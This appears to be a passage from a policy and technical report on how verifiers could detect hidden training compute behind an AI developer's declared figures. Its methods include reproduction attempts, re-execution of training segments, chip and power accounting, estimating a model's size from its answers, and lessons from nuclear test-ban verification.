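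Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. They tested the distinction on copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps it needed to match the baseline. An efficiency gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

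| Change to the model | Their class | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Sparse attention doubled the compute the smaller model needed and made almost no difference to the larger one. It may start to help at some greater size, but the experiment didn't test a model that large. The compute-independent changes also seem to depend partly on compute, since their combined gain almost halved when the model doubled in size. The table covers only two sizes, with runs a twelfth as long as a full one, so it is better evidence that gains change with scale than evidence for any particular classification.

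The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a longer history of small-scale reproduction. Entrants compete to train a model the size of GPT-2 to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible, and each record comes with its architecture and training curves. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach uses these records to estimate that the FLOP needed fell about 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 1.6× a year, with size and data fixed. Better data and better use of it would add roughly another factor of ten, bringing the combined rate to about 2.2× a year. The contest's founder acknowledges that some of the winning tricks work only at this scale.

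At 1.6× a year, a sixfold gain would take nearly four years. A verifier shouldn't use that rate as the baseline for a frontier model, because it excludes better data, post-training and anything that helps only in large runs. But it's a useful estimate of the gains researchers can get from improving the method alone.

Scale dependence also affects how much progress a verifier should expect under a compute cap. Using an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought compares the 21,400-fold gain developers made as their compute grew with the 155-fold gain they would have made at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. At constant compute, the doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13. If that pattern holds at larger scales, progress should slow under a cap for this reason as well as because developers have less compute for experiments. Nobody has good measurements of this for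 reinforcement learning, but Forethought thinks gains there probably depend on scale too.

### What an invention costs to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, provides evidence that a small company with few chips could discover a sixfold improvement without hidden compute. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3 and, for each one, added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

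Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and need no full training run to check. About half would have been possible for a team limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, and about half for a team limited to eight H100s. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 at half utilisation could do in less than a day. So a small research budget does not prove that a developer is hiding compute.

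Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and later work confirming that it held up at scale. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median in 2028 would be 10²⁴ FLOP. So in a few years, a verifier may have more reason to ask where a small developer tested its ideas.

If reproduction shows that a developer's method is useless at 10²² FLOP and excellent at 10²⁴, the method is real, but the developer must have either tested it in a large run or adopted it without knowing whether it would work at that scale. This is a reason to ask how much compute went into developing the method, because those experiments could themselves be the hidden compute.

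### Attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1

The largest public effort to reproduce a surprising result followed DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek published the weights and described the method, but did not release the training data or many of the settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the first few months of attempts. For Open-R1, one of the most thorough attempts, Hugging Face planned to train smaller models on R1's answers, then repeat the reinforcement learning without any such examples, and finally run the whole process together (*How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities*, 2025).

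Many projects worked on the teaching stage. They collected questions, had R1 answer them, usually discarded answers that failed a check, and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on the rest. DeepSeek made its own small models from R1 in much the same way, so the results are comparable. The scores below are percentages on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

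| Project | Training examples | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | 55.5 | 72.6 |
| AM | 1,400,000 | – | 72.7 |
| Light-R1 | 79,000 | – | 73.0 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 31.3 | 68.0 |
| Open-R1 | Part of 220,000 | 36.7 | – |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 20.0 | 63.3 |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | – | 56.7 |

At 32 billion parameters, two teams matched DeepSeek, one of them with a tenth as many examples. At 7 billion, every team fell far short, more likely because of different starting models and settings than because DeepSeek was hiding something. DeepSeek started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, while OpenThoughts and Bespoke-Stratos started from a general one, and nobody outside DeepSeek knew its settings.

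Even the successful replications are weak evidence of how much compute R1 took. The replicas learned from R1's answers, so much of their ability came from R1's own training. To test DeepSeek's figure for R1, somebody would have to repeat the reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3. Zhang and colleagues list 15 open projects that did reinforcement learning, all on models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. TinyZero, from Berkeley, used one with 3 billion. These projects make DeepSeek's account of its method more credible, because they got useful results from the same simple idea of rewarding correct final answers. But they don't show whether R1 took 147,000 chip-hours or several times that.

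### Models trained in the open

Since 2025, open projects have trained models close to the size of the run in the example. The table lists their pre-training compute, calculated as 6ND, with DeepSeek-V3 for comparison.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (largest) | 25 billion | 0.6 trillion | 0.9 × 10²³ |
| Marin Snowball | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
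| Arcee Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Marin 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Beam | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

These runs show whether ideas from small experiments still work at scale. Muon, which appears in the records of the NanoGPT contest, is an optimiser, the algorithm that turns each batch of prediction errors into changes to the parameters. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes using it to train a model with 400 billion total parameters, with no sudden jumps in the loss. Marin's team used a variant of Muon on nearly all the weight matrices in its 535-billion-parameter model (Dial, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, 2026).

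So Muon works at around 10²⁴ FLOP. Measuring how much compute it saves at that scale would take a second run of the same size with the older optimiser, Adam. Reflection used a variant of Adam to train Beam, which has almost the same number of active parameters as Marin's model. But the two models also differ in data and architecture, so comparing them wouldn't isolate Muon's effect.

Marin's own record is more useful to a verifier because it shows how quickly an honest developer can improve when its compute is public. The team published Delphi in May 2026. By September it had a mixture-of-experts recipe that Hall puts at 6.7 times as fast as Delphi's in theory and 3.6 times as fast in practice on Google's TPU v4 chips. Snowball achieved a similar result with a different approach. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball's base model beats the earlier Marin 32B, on the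 tests Marin published with the 32B, after a tenth of the FLOP.

On paper, both gains are larger than the sixfold gap in the example, and there is no reason to suspect hidden chips. But Marin was improving on its own earlier models rather than on the best available, and its newer recipes adopted methods that other developers were already using, such as mixture-of-experts. These catch-up gains don't show that a developer at the frontier could do the same.

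Open runs also provide a baseline that doesn't depend on anyone's declaration. The trend estimates rely mostly on outsiders' guesses about compute, whereas Marin's training curves were public during the 535B run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave a predicted score on a standard benchmark before the run ended. If a state declares 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that does no better than Marin's, the open recipe shows that this was enough compute, so there is no unexplained gain to investigate.

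*斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, puts the compute for the whole 535B run at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the compute for its ladder of four small models at about 1% of that. The small models showed abnormal gradients, a sign that training might become unstable, and the team changed the recipe before starting the large run.

### What success and failure mean

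If a recipe reproduces a model's strength with the declared compute, the developer didn't need hidden chips, but it may still have used them. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on a 120-billion-parameter model, separates these two questions in its release. The published code lets other people run the training process, but it takes the internal logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to establish how the developer produced the released weights.

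A reproduction can also succeed when the developer has hidden compute. The developer could secretly train a large model, use it to write millions of excellent examples, and include them in the published recipe. Anyone who followed the recipe would get a strong model with the declared compute, but that figure would leave out the secret training run. The verifier therefore has to ask where the training text came from and, for synthetic text, which model wrote it.

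A failed reproduction is harder to interpret, because honest recipes often fail when other teams try them. One common reason is that the data differs. Reflection describes its pre-training in detail, but its pipeline uses a private program to extract text from web pages. Standard open filters would have discarded 80–88% of the tokens in its mathematics, code and science collections from the web. A team that rebuilt Beam from the report with ordinary tools would train on different text. Even with open data, results depend on the mixture. Marin's team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often to sample each kind of document, according to Held's *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (2026).

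A reproduction can also fail because the team lacks know-how. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how Marin scaled up its own recipe, which had worked at 8 billion parameters. At 32 billion, the loss became unstable after 70,000 to 80,000 steps, until the team changed the recipe. The team later found leftover contaminated mathematics data and a fault in how it shuffled the text. An outside team with less patience might have reported that the method didn't work above 8 billion parameters.

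Published settings can be wrong for a new situation. When Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTM with the recommended amount of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, its loss was 6.5, compared with 5.9 without dropout.

To illustrate how much these problems matter with invented numbers, suppose the verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is hiding compute, and that a dishonest developer's recipe would reproduce the model 10% of the time. After the reproduction attempt, the verifier can use Bayes' rule to update the 20% estimate.

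| What the developer shares | Honest recipes that reproduce | Chance of hiding after success | Chance of hiding after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper | 60% | 4% | 36% |
| Code, data and staff time | 95% | 3% | 82% |

A success is reassuring in both rows. A failure is much stronger evidence when the developer has shared everything and helped, because few innocent explanations remain. But if the developer can hide compute in the data, a success would leave the 20% almost unchanged, because a dishonest recipe might reproduce 90% of the time.

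### When the developer keeps its method secret

Most of the strongest models come without a training recipe, and a more complete technical report wouldn't necessarily include one. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, uses indicators such as the compute of the final training run to one significant figure, how long the run took, and the number and type of chips. If a developer disclosed all of these, a verifier could check FLOP against chip-hours, as with DeepSeek-V3, but wouldn't have enough information to reproduce the model.

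An honest developer has the same commercial reasons for secrecy that Anthropic had when it redacted METR's evidence, and these reasons get stronger as the innovation gets larger. Refusing to share a method is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

Without the recipe, the verifier can still compare the model with the best open one, but has to allow for how far open projects lag. Feuer puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. If efficiency improves 3× a year, that lag corresponds to a 2.3- to 3.9-fold difference in efficiency. At 10× a year, the difference is 5.6- to 18-fold, which could explain the whole sixfold gap. The strongest closed models may be even further ahead. To learn more, the verifier would have to see the developer's records or have the developer repeat part of the declared run in front of inspectors.

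## Training records, re-execution and chip accounts

A developer training a large model keeps the code, the settings, the text in the order the model read it, and a series of checkpoints in case something goes wrong. An inspector with access to these records can rerun a small part of the training and check whether the result matches. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for enforcing training rules based on this idea, and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tests parts of that system on real models.

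### Repeating part of the run

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, and few developers would hand their data and weights to a foreign inspector. The two papers get around both problems with a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. The developer computes a hash of the code, the data and every checkpoint, and gives the hashes to the verifier. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the file. After this step the developer can't change its records unnoticed, and the verifier has learned nothing about what is in them.
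2. The verifier picks segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
3. The developer loads the files for those segments onto a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The files have to match the hashes.
4. The cluster starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of a segment and trains on the recorded text with the recorded code.
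5. The cluster compares the model it ends up with to the developer's next checkpoint, and reports only whether the two agree.

The segments to check must be chosen after the developer has committed to hashes of its training records, so that it can't know in advance which ones will be checked. *SciCheck* (2026) picks them with a random number that doesn't exist until then, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. After the draw, the developer can delete the checkpoints that weren't picked.

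Two honest runs of the same segment almost never end with identical numbers. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which thousands of them add things up. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that if the hash of a re-trained model differs from the hash of the original, the difference proves nothing. So the comparison in the last step has to allow for noise. Choi and colleagues measure the gap between the two models relative to how far the segment moved the weights:

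error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½ (‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the developer's checkpoint at the end, and Ŵ is the inspector's version of W. The double bars denote Euclidean distance across all the parameters. If both versions moved 10 units from the start and ended 0.1 units apart, the error is 1%. Rerunning an honest segment several times shows how large the error normally gets, and the inspector sets the tolerance a little above that.

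Choi and colleagues tested re-execution on a copy of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens and saved every 1,000 steps. In one segment they secretly added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% computer code. Re-running the segment exposed both additions.

Other researchers have worked on the noise itself. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model whose every training step anyone can repeat bit for bit on an ordinary computer, though its central operations run several times slower than the standard ones. *OVIG* (2026) measures how much honestly produced results differ between kinds of chip, which would help a verifier who doesn't own the developer's hardware. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which the developer's own machines fingerprint the model at every step and replay a few randomly chosen steps. On a model with 2 billion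 parameters, this slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19. DeepSeek-V3 has over 300 times as many parameters, and nobody has published a test of any of these methods near that size.

### How much an inspector has to repeat

If a fraction q of the segments are false and the inspector repeats k of them, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 235,000 steps, or 2,350 segments with a checkpoint every 100 steps. Repeating 60 of them would use 2.6% of the original compute, about three days on a thousand H100s running at a third of their peak speed. This would give a 95% chance of catching a record in which 5% of the segments are false, and a 45% chance if 1% are.

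Storage is a bigger obstacle than compute. A full checkpoint of V3 takes about 8 terabytes if the developer stores each parameter and the optimiser's two running averages as 32-bit numbers, so 2,350 checkpoints would take 19 petabytes. One checkpoint would also fill the memory of a hundred H800s, so the trusted cluster can't be tiny. *SciCheck*'s rule for deleting checkpoints would help. Choi and colleagues suggest another solution, in which the developer saves few checkpoints and the verifier asks it to repeat a chosen segment with more closely spaced ones. The verifier then chooses a shorter segment between those checkpoints and repeats the process until the remaining segment takes little compute to check.

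They also found a test that uses little enough compute to run on every segment. Right after a language model trains on a segment, its loss on that text is unusually low compared with its loss on text it hasn't trained on, and this effect fades as training continues. An inspector can therefore test a small sample of the recorded text on the checkpoints before and after the segment to check whether the model was trained on it at that point. When the inspector samples 1% of the text, the new tests use about 1.3% of the training compute.

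The memory test catches a developer that claims to have trained on more data than it did. It can't catch one that hides compute by training on more data than it recorded, because an inspector can't test for text that isn't in the record. Only repeating segments of the training run reveals that extra training.

Large amounts of compute hidden in the declared run are easy to find this way. If a developer had used six times the declared computation there, nearly every segment would be wrong, so repeating a handful would be enough to detect it. Choi and colleagues' method has trouble detecting modest additions confined to a few segments, but those couldn't explain a sixfold gain.

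A record can also be internally consistent but describe the wrong run, such as one that started from an already trained model. To rule this out, Choi and colleagues calculate the random seed from a hash of the data set. The seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of the training text. Changing one character of the data changes both completely, so the developer can't choose a convenient starting point, and the inspector can recalculate the seed from the data to check it.

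The seed doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model writes much of its training text during training, so nobody knows the data in advance. This is a serious gap now that developers put so much compute into that stage. Verifiers may be able to close part of it by checking the text the model wrote. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier who knows the hardware, the weights and the set-up can reproduce a model's outputs exactly. Checking a random sample takes only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors running continuously, however large the operation.

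Baker and colleagues reviewed this area in July 2025. They split the task into two questions, first whether the recorded training gives the recorded result, and second whether anyone could have produced such a record without doing the training. A verifier can answer the first by repeating segments of the training. For the second, they list more than a dozen further conditions a verifier could impose, including the random start and order, a limit on the compute available to fake a record, and smooth improvement along the curve that scaling laws predict. They don't know which of these would be enough, and they note that few experiments have been done.

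### What a passed check says about a surprising model

Suppose a state lets inspectors check the training records of a model like DeepSeek-V3, whose capability seems too high for its declared 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the records pass. The inspectors then know that the model started from random weights and reached its final weights by training on the recorded text, and they can count the operations from the code and the number of tokens. They can also rule out a declaration of only half the true compute, because half the training would be missing from the records. V3's published details and test scores would not have revealed such a false declaration.

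They should also confirm that the model they checked is the one customers use. If customers can reach it only through the developer's servers, the trusted cluster can run the checked weights on a few customers' questions and compare its answers with the ones the customers received.

Once the check has passed, the model's unusual strength must come from the training recipe or the training text. This helps an honest developer with a better algorithm, because the inspectors have watched the algorithm work. But neither a passed check nor a successful reproduction shows whether an undeclared larger model wrote some of the text.

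Baker and colleagues suggest tracing a random sample of the training data. For each document, the developer would point to its place in a public collection, name the company that supplied it, or produce the program that generated it. If 300 randomly chosen documents all have a good explanation, inspectors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the documents lack one. But the web now contains a lot of AI-generated text, so finding a document on a public page doesn't show who wrote it. Baker and colleagues would also require every model that does large-scale work to have a declared training history.

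Re-execution also doesn't cover the experiments behind the recipe. A developer may have found its improvement by training fifty other models, and a verifier learns nothing about them by repeating segments of the final run. To account for those experiments, the verifier needs to know what the developer's other chips were doing.

### Adding up the chips' time

Compute accounting means comparing what a set of chips could have done with what the developer says they did. If the declared work fills nearly all the time available, there is no room for a large secret run. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do it with sensors outside the chips. The simplest only needs to know which chips were running and for how long:

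accounted chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

The verifier subtracts this from the chip-hours it measured, for instance with electricity meters. The result depends heavily on the utilisation the verifier assumes. Baker and colleagues say utilisation of AI chips can range from below 1% to around 90%.

V3 shows how much the result depends on the assumed utilisation. DeepSeek declared 2.788 million chip-hours, and at a utilisation of one third the declared operations account for all of them. But a careful verifier would assume a higher utilisation, so that an unusually efficient developer couldn't hide extra work. At the 39% that DeepSeek's engineers measured, the same operations account for 2.38 million chip-hours and leave 15% unexplained. At 50%, which Baker and colleagues say developers commonly reach in training, a third of the chip-hours are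 unexplained, even if DeepSeek told the truth. They propose that the verifier help honest developers reach the assumed utilisation and perhaps pay them for it.

The alternative is to measure the work more directly. One option is to estimate the number of operations from power use, and another is to compare the pattern of power use over time with what the declared work should produce. Both are hard because the energy a chip needs per operation varies with the task, the temperature and the clock speed. This research is at an early stage: *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from a single Nvidia H200, a newer version of the H100. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording hashes of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, which the developer would later have to show match its declared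 work.

For rented chips, cloud companies already have much of the information in their billing and usage logs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they use these logs to calculate each customer's total FLOP, with the same hardware formula the Commission uses, and report it to the American export authorities twice a year. The companies would have to share information with each other, because one customer can rent from several of them.

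How well accounting works on a surprising model depends mostly on how many chips its developer has. If V3 took six times the declared compute, the undeclared part would be 1.65 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 14 million chip-hours at a third of peak speed. A company with only 2,048 chips would have needed to devote all of them to that computation for more than nine months, which would stand out in its accounts. But SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips, which supply 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. The undeclared compute would be 13% of that, so a verifier whose utilisation estimate is off by 15% wouldn't notice it.

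Shavit's original plan would do better here, because it samples individual chips rather than relying on totals. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, built-in software on every chip would save a hash of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would have to produce a training record that leads to any hash an inspector found. A secret run occupying 6,400 of 50,000 chips for 90 days would leave traces on about one chip in eight, so inspecting 17 chips at random would give a 90% chance of finding one. But the saved hashes have to be trustworthy. Shavit noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips already in use might lack the security features this needs. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still thought the features in current and upcoming chips were unlikely to be robust.

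### Estimating a model's size from its answers

All of these checks need the developer's cooperation. Without it, a verifier can still try to estimate the parameter count in the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. It can count the parameters directly if the model's weights are open. For a closed model, it can try to infer the number from what the model knows, because storing some kinds of knowledge takes up parameters.

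A model can work out the answer to a maths problem, but it must have stored a fact such as the year an obscure museum opened. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions about such facts at seven levels of obscurity. The share of correct answers rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit). When Li estimated each model's size from the other models' results, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 2 and 86% within a factor of 3. The 90% interval for a new model runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate.

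This measure's main advantage for a verifier is that it hasn't changed over time. On ordinary benchmarks, small new models match large old ones, which makes it hard to tell algorithmic progress from hidden compute. Li compared 100 models by release date and found no significant improvement in factual recall at a given size. So if a developer declares a conventional model of 50 billion parameters and it recalls facts like one of 300 billion, better algorithms are unlikely to explain the difference.

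Estimating training compute from size is much less reliable. Li found that recall in mixture-of-experts models follows the total number of parameters better than the number active for each token, but training compute depends on the active ones. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. If a verifier had only the model's answers, and its estimate from them matched the total exactly, the interval would still run from about 220 billion to 2 trillion. Even if the verifier also knew V3's ratio of total to active parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens, the compute could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In practice it would know neither. If a developer hid compute by training on more text with the same number of parameters, its model might not look any larger.

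Models also refuse some questions for safety reasons, which makes them look smaller. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that models' accuracy in recalling scholarly references depends on both parameter count and how often the topic appears in the training data. Its formula explained about 60% of the variation among 16 models. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) reduces the effect of topic frequency by using texts that nearly every developer trains on, such as classic novels and scripture. The method measures how accurately a model continues fragments of these texts, and gives only a minimum size.

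Wrong answers may be better evidence of a model's origin than right ones, since two models that invent the same false date for the same obscure event probably have a common origin. Li found that agreement on wrong answers separates models that share weights, models that share a base but had different post-training, and models trained from scratch. A verifier could use this to question a claim that a model was trained from scratch. It might also hint at distillation, though Li presents it only as an addition to existing tests for that.

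### How many chips would be missing

A verifier can convert a capability gain into the number of chips needed to explain it, then look for those chips. If hidden compute explains all of a sixfold gain on V3's declared 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the real total would be 1.98 × 10²⁵ FLOP, of which 1.65 × 10²⁵ was hidden. An H100 at a third of its peak speed does 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 2.56 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so the hidden part would take about 6,400 H100s running for 90 days.

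The factor of six is uncertain. On the Rosetta Stone scale, the same test result could correspond to anywhere from 3.9 to 12 times the compute, depending on which models the verifier used to calibrate the scale. The table is based on one kilowatt per chip, including the equipment around it.

| Gain read as | Hidden FLOP | H100s for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 | 1.3 MW |
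| 3.9× | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 3,700 | 3.7 MW |
| 6× | 1.65 × 10²⁵ | 6,400 | 6.4 MW |
| 12× | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 14,200 | 14 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect only sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. So satellites could be expected to find the site only under the highest of the three readings of that test result.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. A site with 6,400 H100s falls in that gap, and nobody has shown whether satellites would find it. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the limit to cooling, because a 10-megawatt data centre needs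 large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building, while a 1-megawatt one uses the same sort of unit as a hospital or hotel.

Electricity records have similar limits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and smelters and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. A steady load of 6 megawatts is a reason to look at a building, but it doesn't show what the building is used for.

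This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a verifier could rule out even a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. So a satellite search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the developer is honest, but an unexplained data centre of about the right size would be a strong reason to ask questions.

### Who owns the chips

Counting chips from the factory onwards avoids the need to find buildings. Epoch AI has made the most complete public count, which Koopmanschap and Barten report. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million have smaller or unknown owners.

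The 6,400 missing chips would be 0.14% of the untraced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million, which is still more than 150 times as many as the hidden run needs. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has located data centres that hold about 15% of all the chips, though it looked only for large ones.

Governments could do much better than this. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each state collects several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors and compares them with the clusters its companies have declared. International inspectors then spot-check the sales. Shavit proposed a permanent directory of every chip and its current owner. That is feasible because few factories can make such chips; there were fewer than two dozen worldwide when Shavit wrote.

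The directory would have to be very accurate. A shortfall of 6,400 chips would be hard to overlook at a company with 50,000, where it is 13% of the total. In a country with 1.12 million it is only 0.6%, and losses, resales and clerical mistakes could easily add up to that. A verifier could rule out hidden chips as the explanation for a sixfold gain only if the whole national account balanced to within a few thousand chips. Even if 6,400 chips were missing, that would not show that anyone had trained a model on them.

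Random inspections would keep such a directory accurate. Shavit assumed that 10 million chips existed, each three times as fast as an H100, and calculated that inspecting 232,000 of them a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. If one inspector can check a thousand chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

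Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, because an inspection early in a run finds nothing illegal yet. The suspected total of 1.98 × 10²⁵ is just under twice a cap of 10²⁵, so a threshold set at the cap would not guarantee catching it. To be sure of catching it, a verifier would have to set the inspection threshold below the cap and inspect proportionally more chips. There are also about twice as many chips now as Shavit assumed.

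### Asking the people involved

Training a frontier model takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the GPT-4 paper, 529 in the Llama 3 paper and 1,254 in the Gemini paper. These counts exclude most of the staff who build and run the data centres. Many of these people would know something inconsistent with a false declaration, perhaps without realising it.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors ask employees either to check the parts of a declaration they know about or to describe their work, which the inspectors would then compare with the declaration. Staff would regularly visit an office controlled by the verifier, so that no single visit would identify someone as a whistleblower. Payments can also encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

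Interviews can also support a developer's claim of algorithmic innovation. If a sixfold improvement is real, someone invented it and can explain what they tried first, why it failed and when the results changed. Several people questioned separately would find it difficult to make up such a history. Anthropic relied on interviews like these when it attributed its own gains to human research.

Baker and colleagues consider these methods the quickest to set up because they need no new hardware, but are unsure how reliable the methods are. A small, loyal group might keep a secret, and as AI systems take over more of the research and engineering, fewer people will know enough to reveal one.

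## Acting when the evidence is ambiguous

A verifier may check the records, count the chips and interview the staff, and still not know whether a sixfold gain came from a better method or from hidden chips. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear tests for more than a decade, and much of it came from a badly calibrated baseline.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for the FLOP caps they propose. Each country checked the other from a distance by recording the seismic waves from an explosion and estimating its yield from their magnitude.

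The conversion depends on the rock. The mantle under the American test site in Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the signal, while the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits it well. With Y as the yield in kilotons, the formulas that seismologists later settled on are roughly:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

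A test at Semipalatinsk at the legal limit of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.1. The Nevada formula converts that magnitude to about 470 kilotons, three times the limit.

American officials knew that the rock was different, but for years they corrected for it too little. In January 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The treaty's protocol called for each side to give the other geological data and the yields of two past tests from each distinct area, so that both could calibrate their formulas. But they would exchange the data only on ratification, and the administration didn't want to ratify a treaty it thought it couldn't verify.

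In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union measured one explosion at each country's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists took part in a test in Nevada in August, and American scientists in one at Semipalatinsk in September. The Americans ran a cable down a hole drilled close to the Soviet explosive. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the Americans calculated the yield from the speed of the crushing, without a seismic formula.

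The Soviet test registered at about magnitude 6.0, which corresponds to 370 kilotons under the Nevada formula and about 120 under the Semipalatinsk one. The governments had planned a yield of 100 to 150 kilotons. A new protocol then allowed on-site measurement of any test planned above 50 kilotons, and the treaty came into force in December 1990.

A verifier of a compute cap also has to estimate the quantity that the agreement limits, in this case compute, from a model's observed capability. It also bases this estimate on the few cases it knows well, such as Meta's LLaMA models, and the choice among them can change the estimate by a factor of almost three, about as much as the Nevada error.

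The comparison with nuclear testing breaks down because training methods keep changing. The rock under Semipalatinsk doesn't change, so a few measured explosions could calibrate the site for good. If training efficiency improves 10× a year, a baseline that nobody updates is off by a factor of three within six months. At 3× a year, the error takes a year to get that large. Each developer also has its own methods and changes them deliberately, so calibrating on one company helps little with the next. And the Soviet Union lost little by revealing its geology to Americans, whereas a training method may be a developer's most valuable secret.

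### How much doubt to accept

Better measurement reduces doubt, but governments still have to decide how much doubt to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. The talks failed, partly for this reason, and the treaty the countries signed later that year left underground testing legal.

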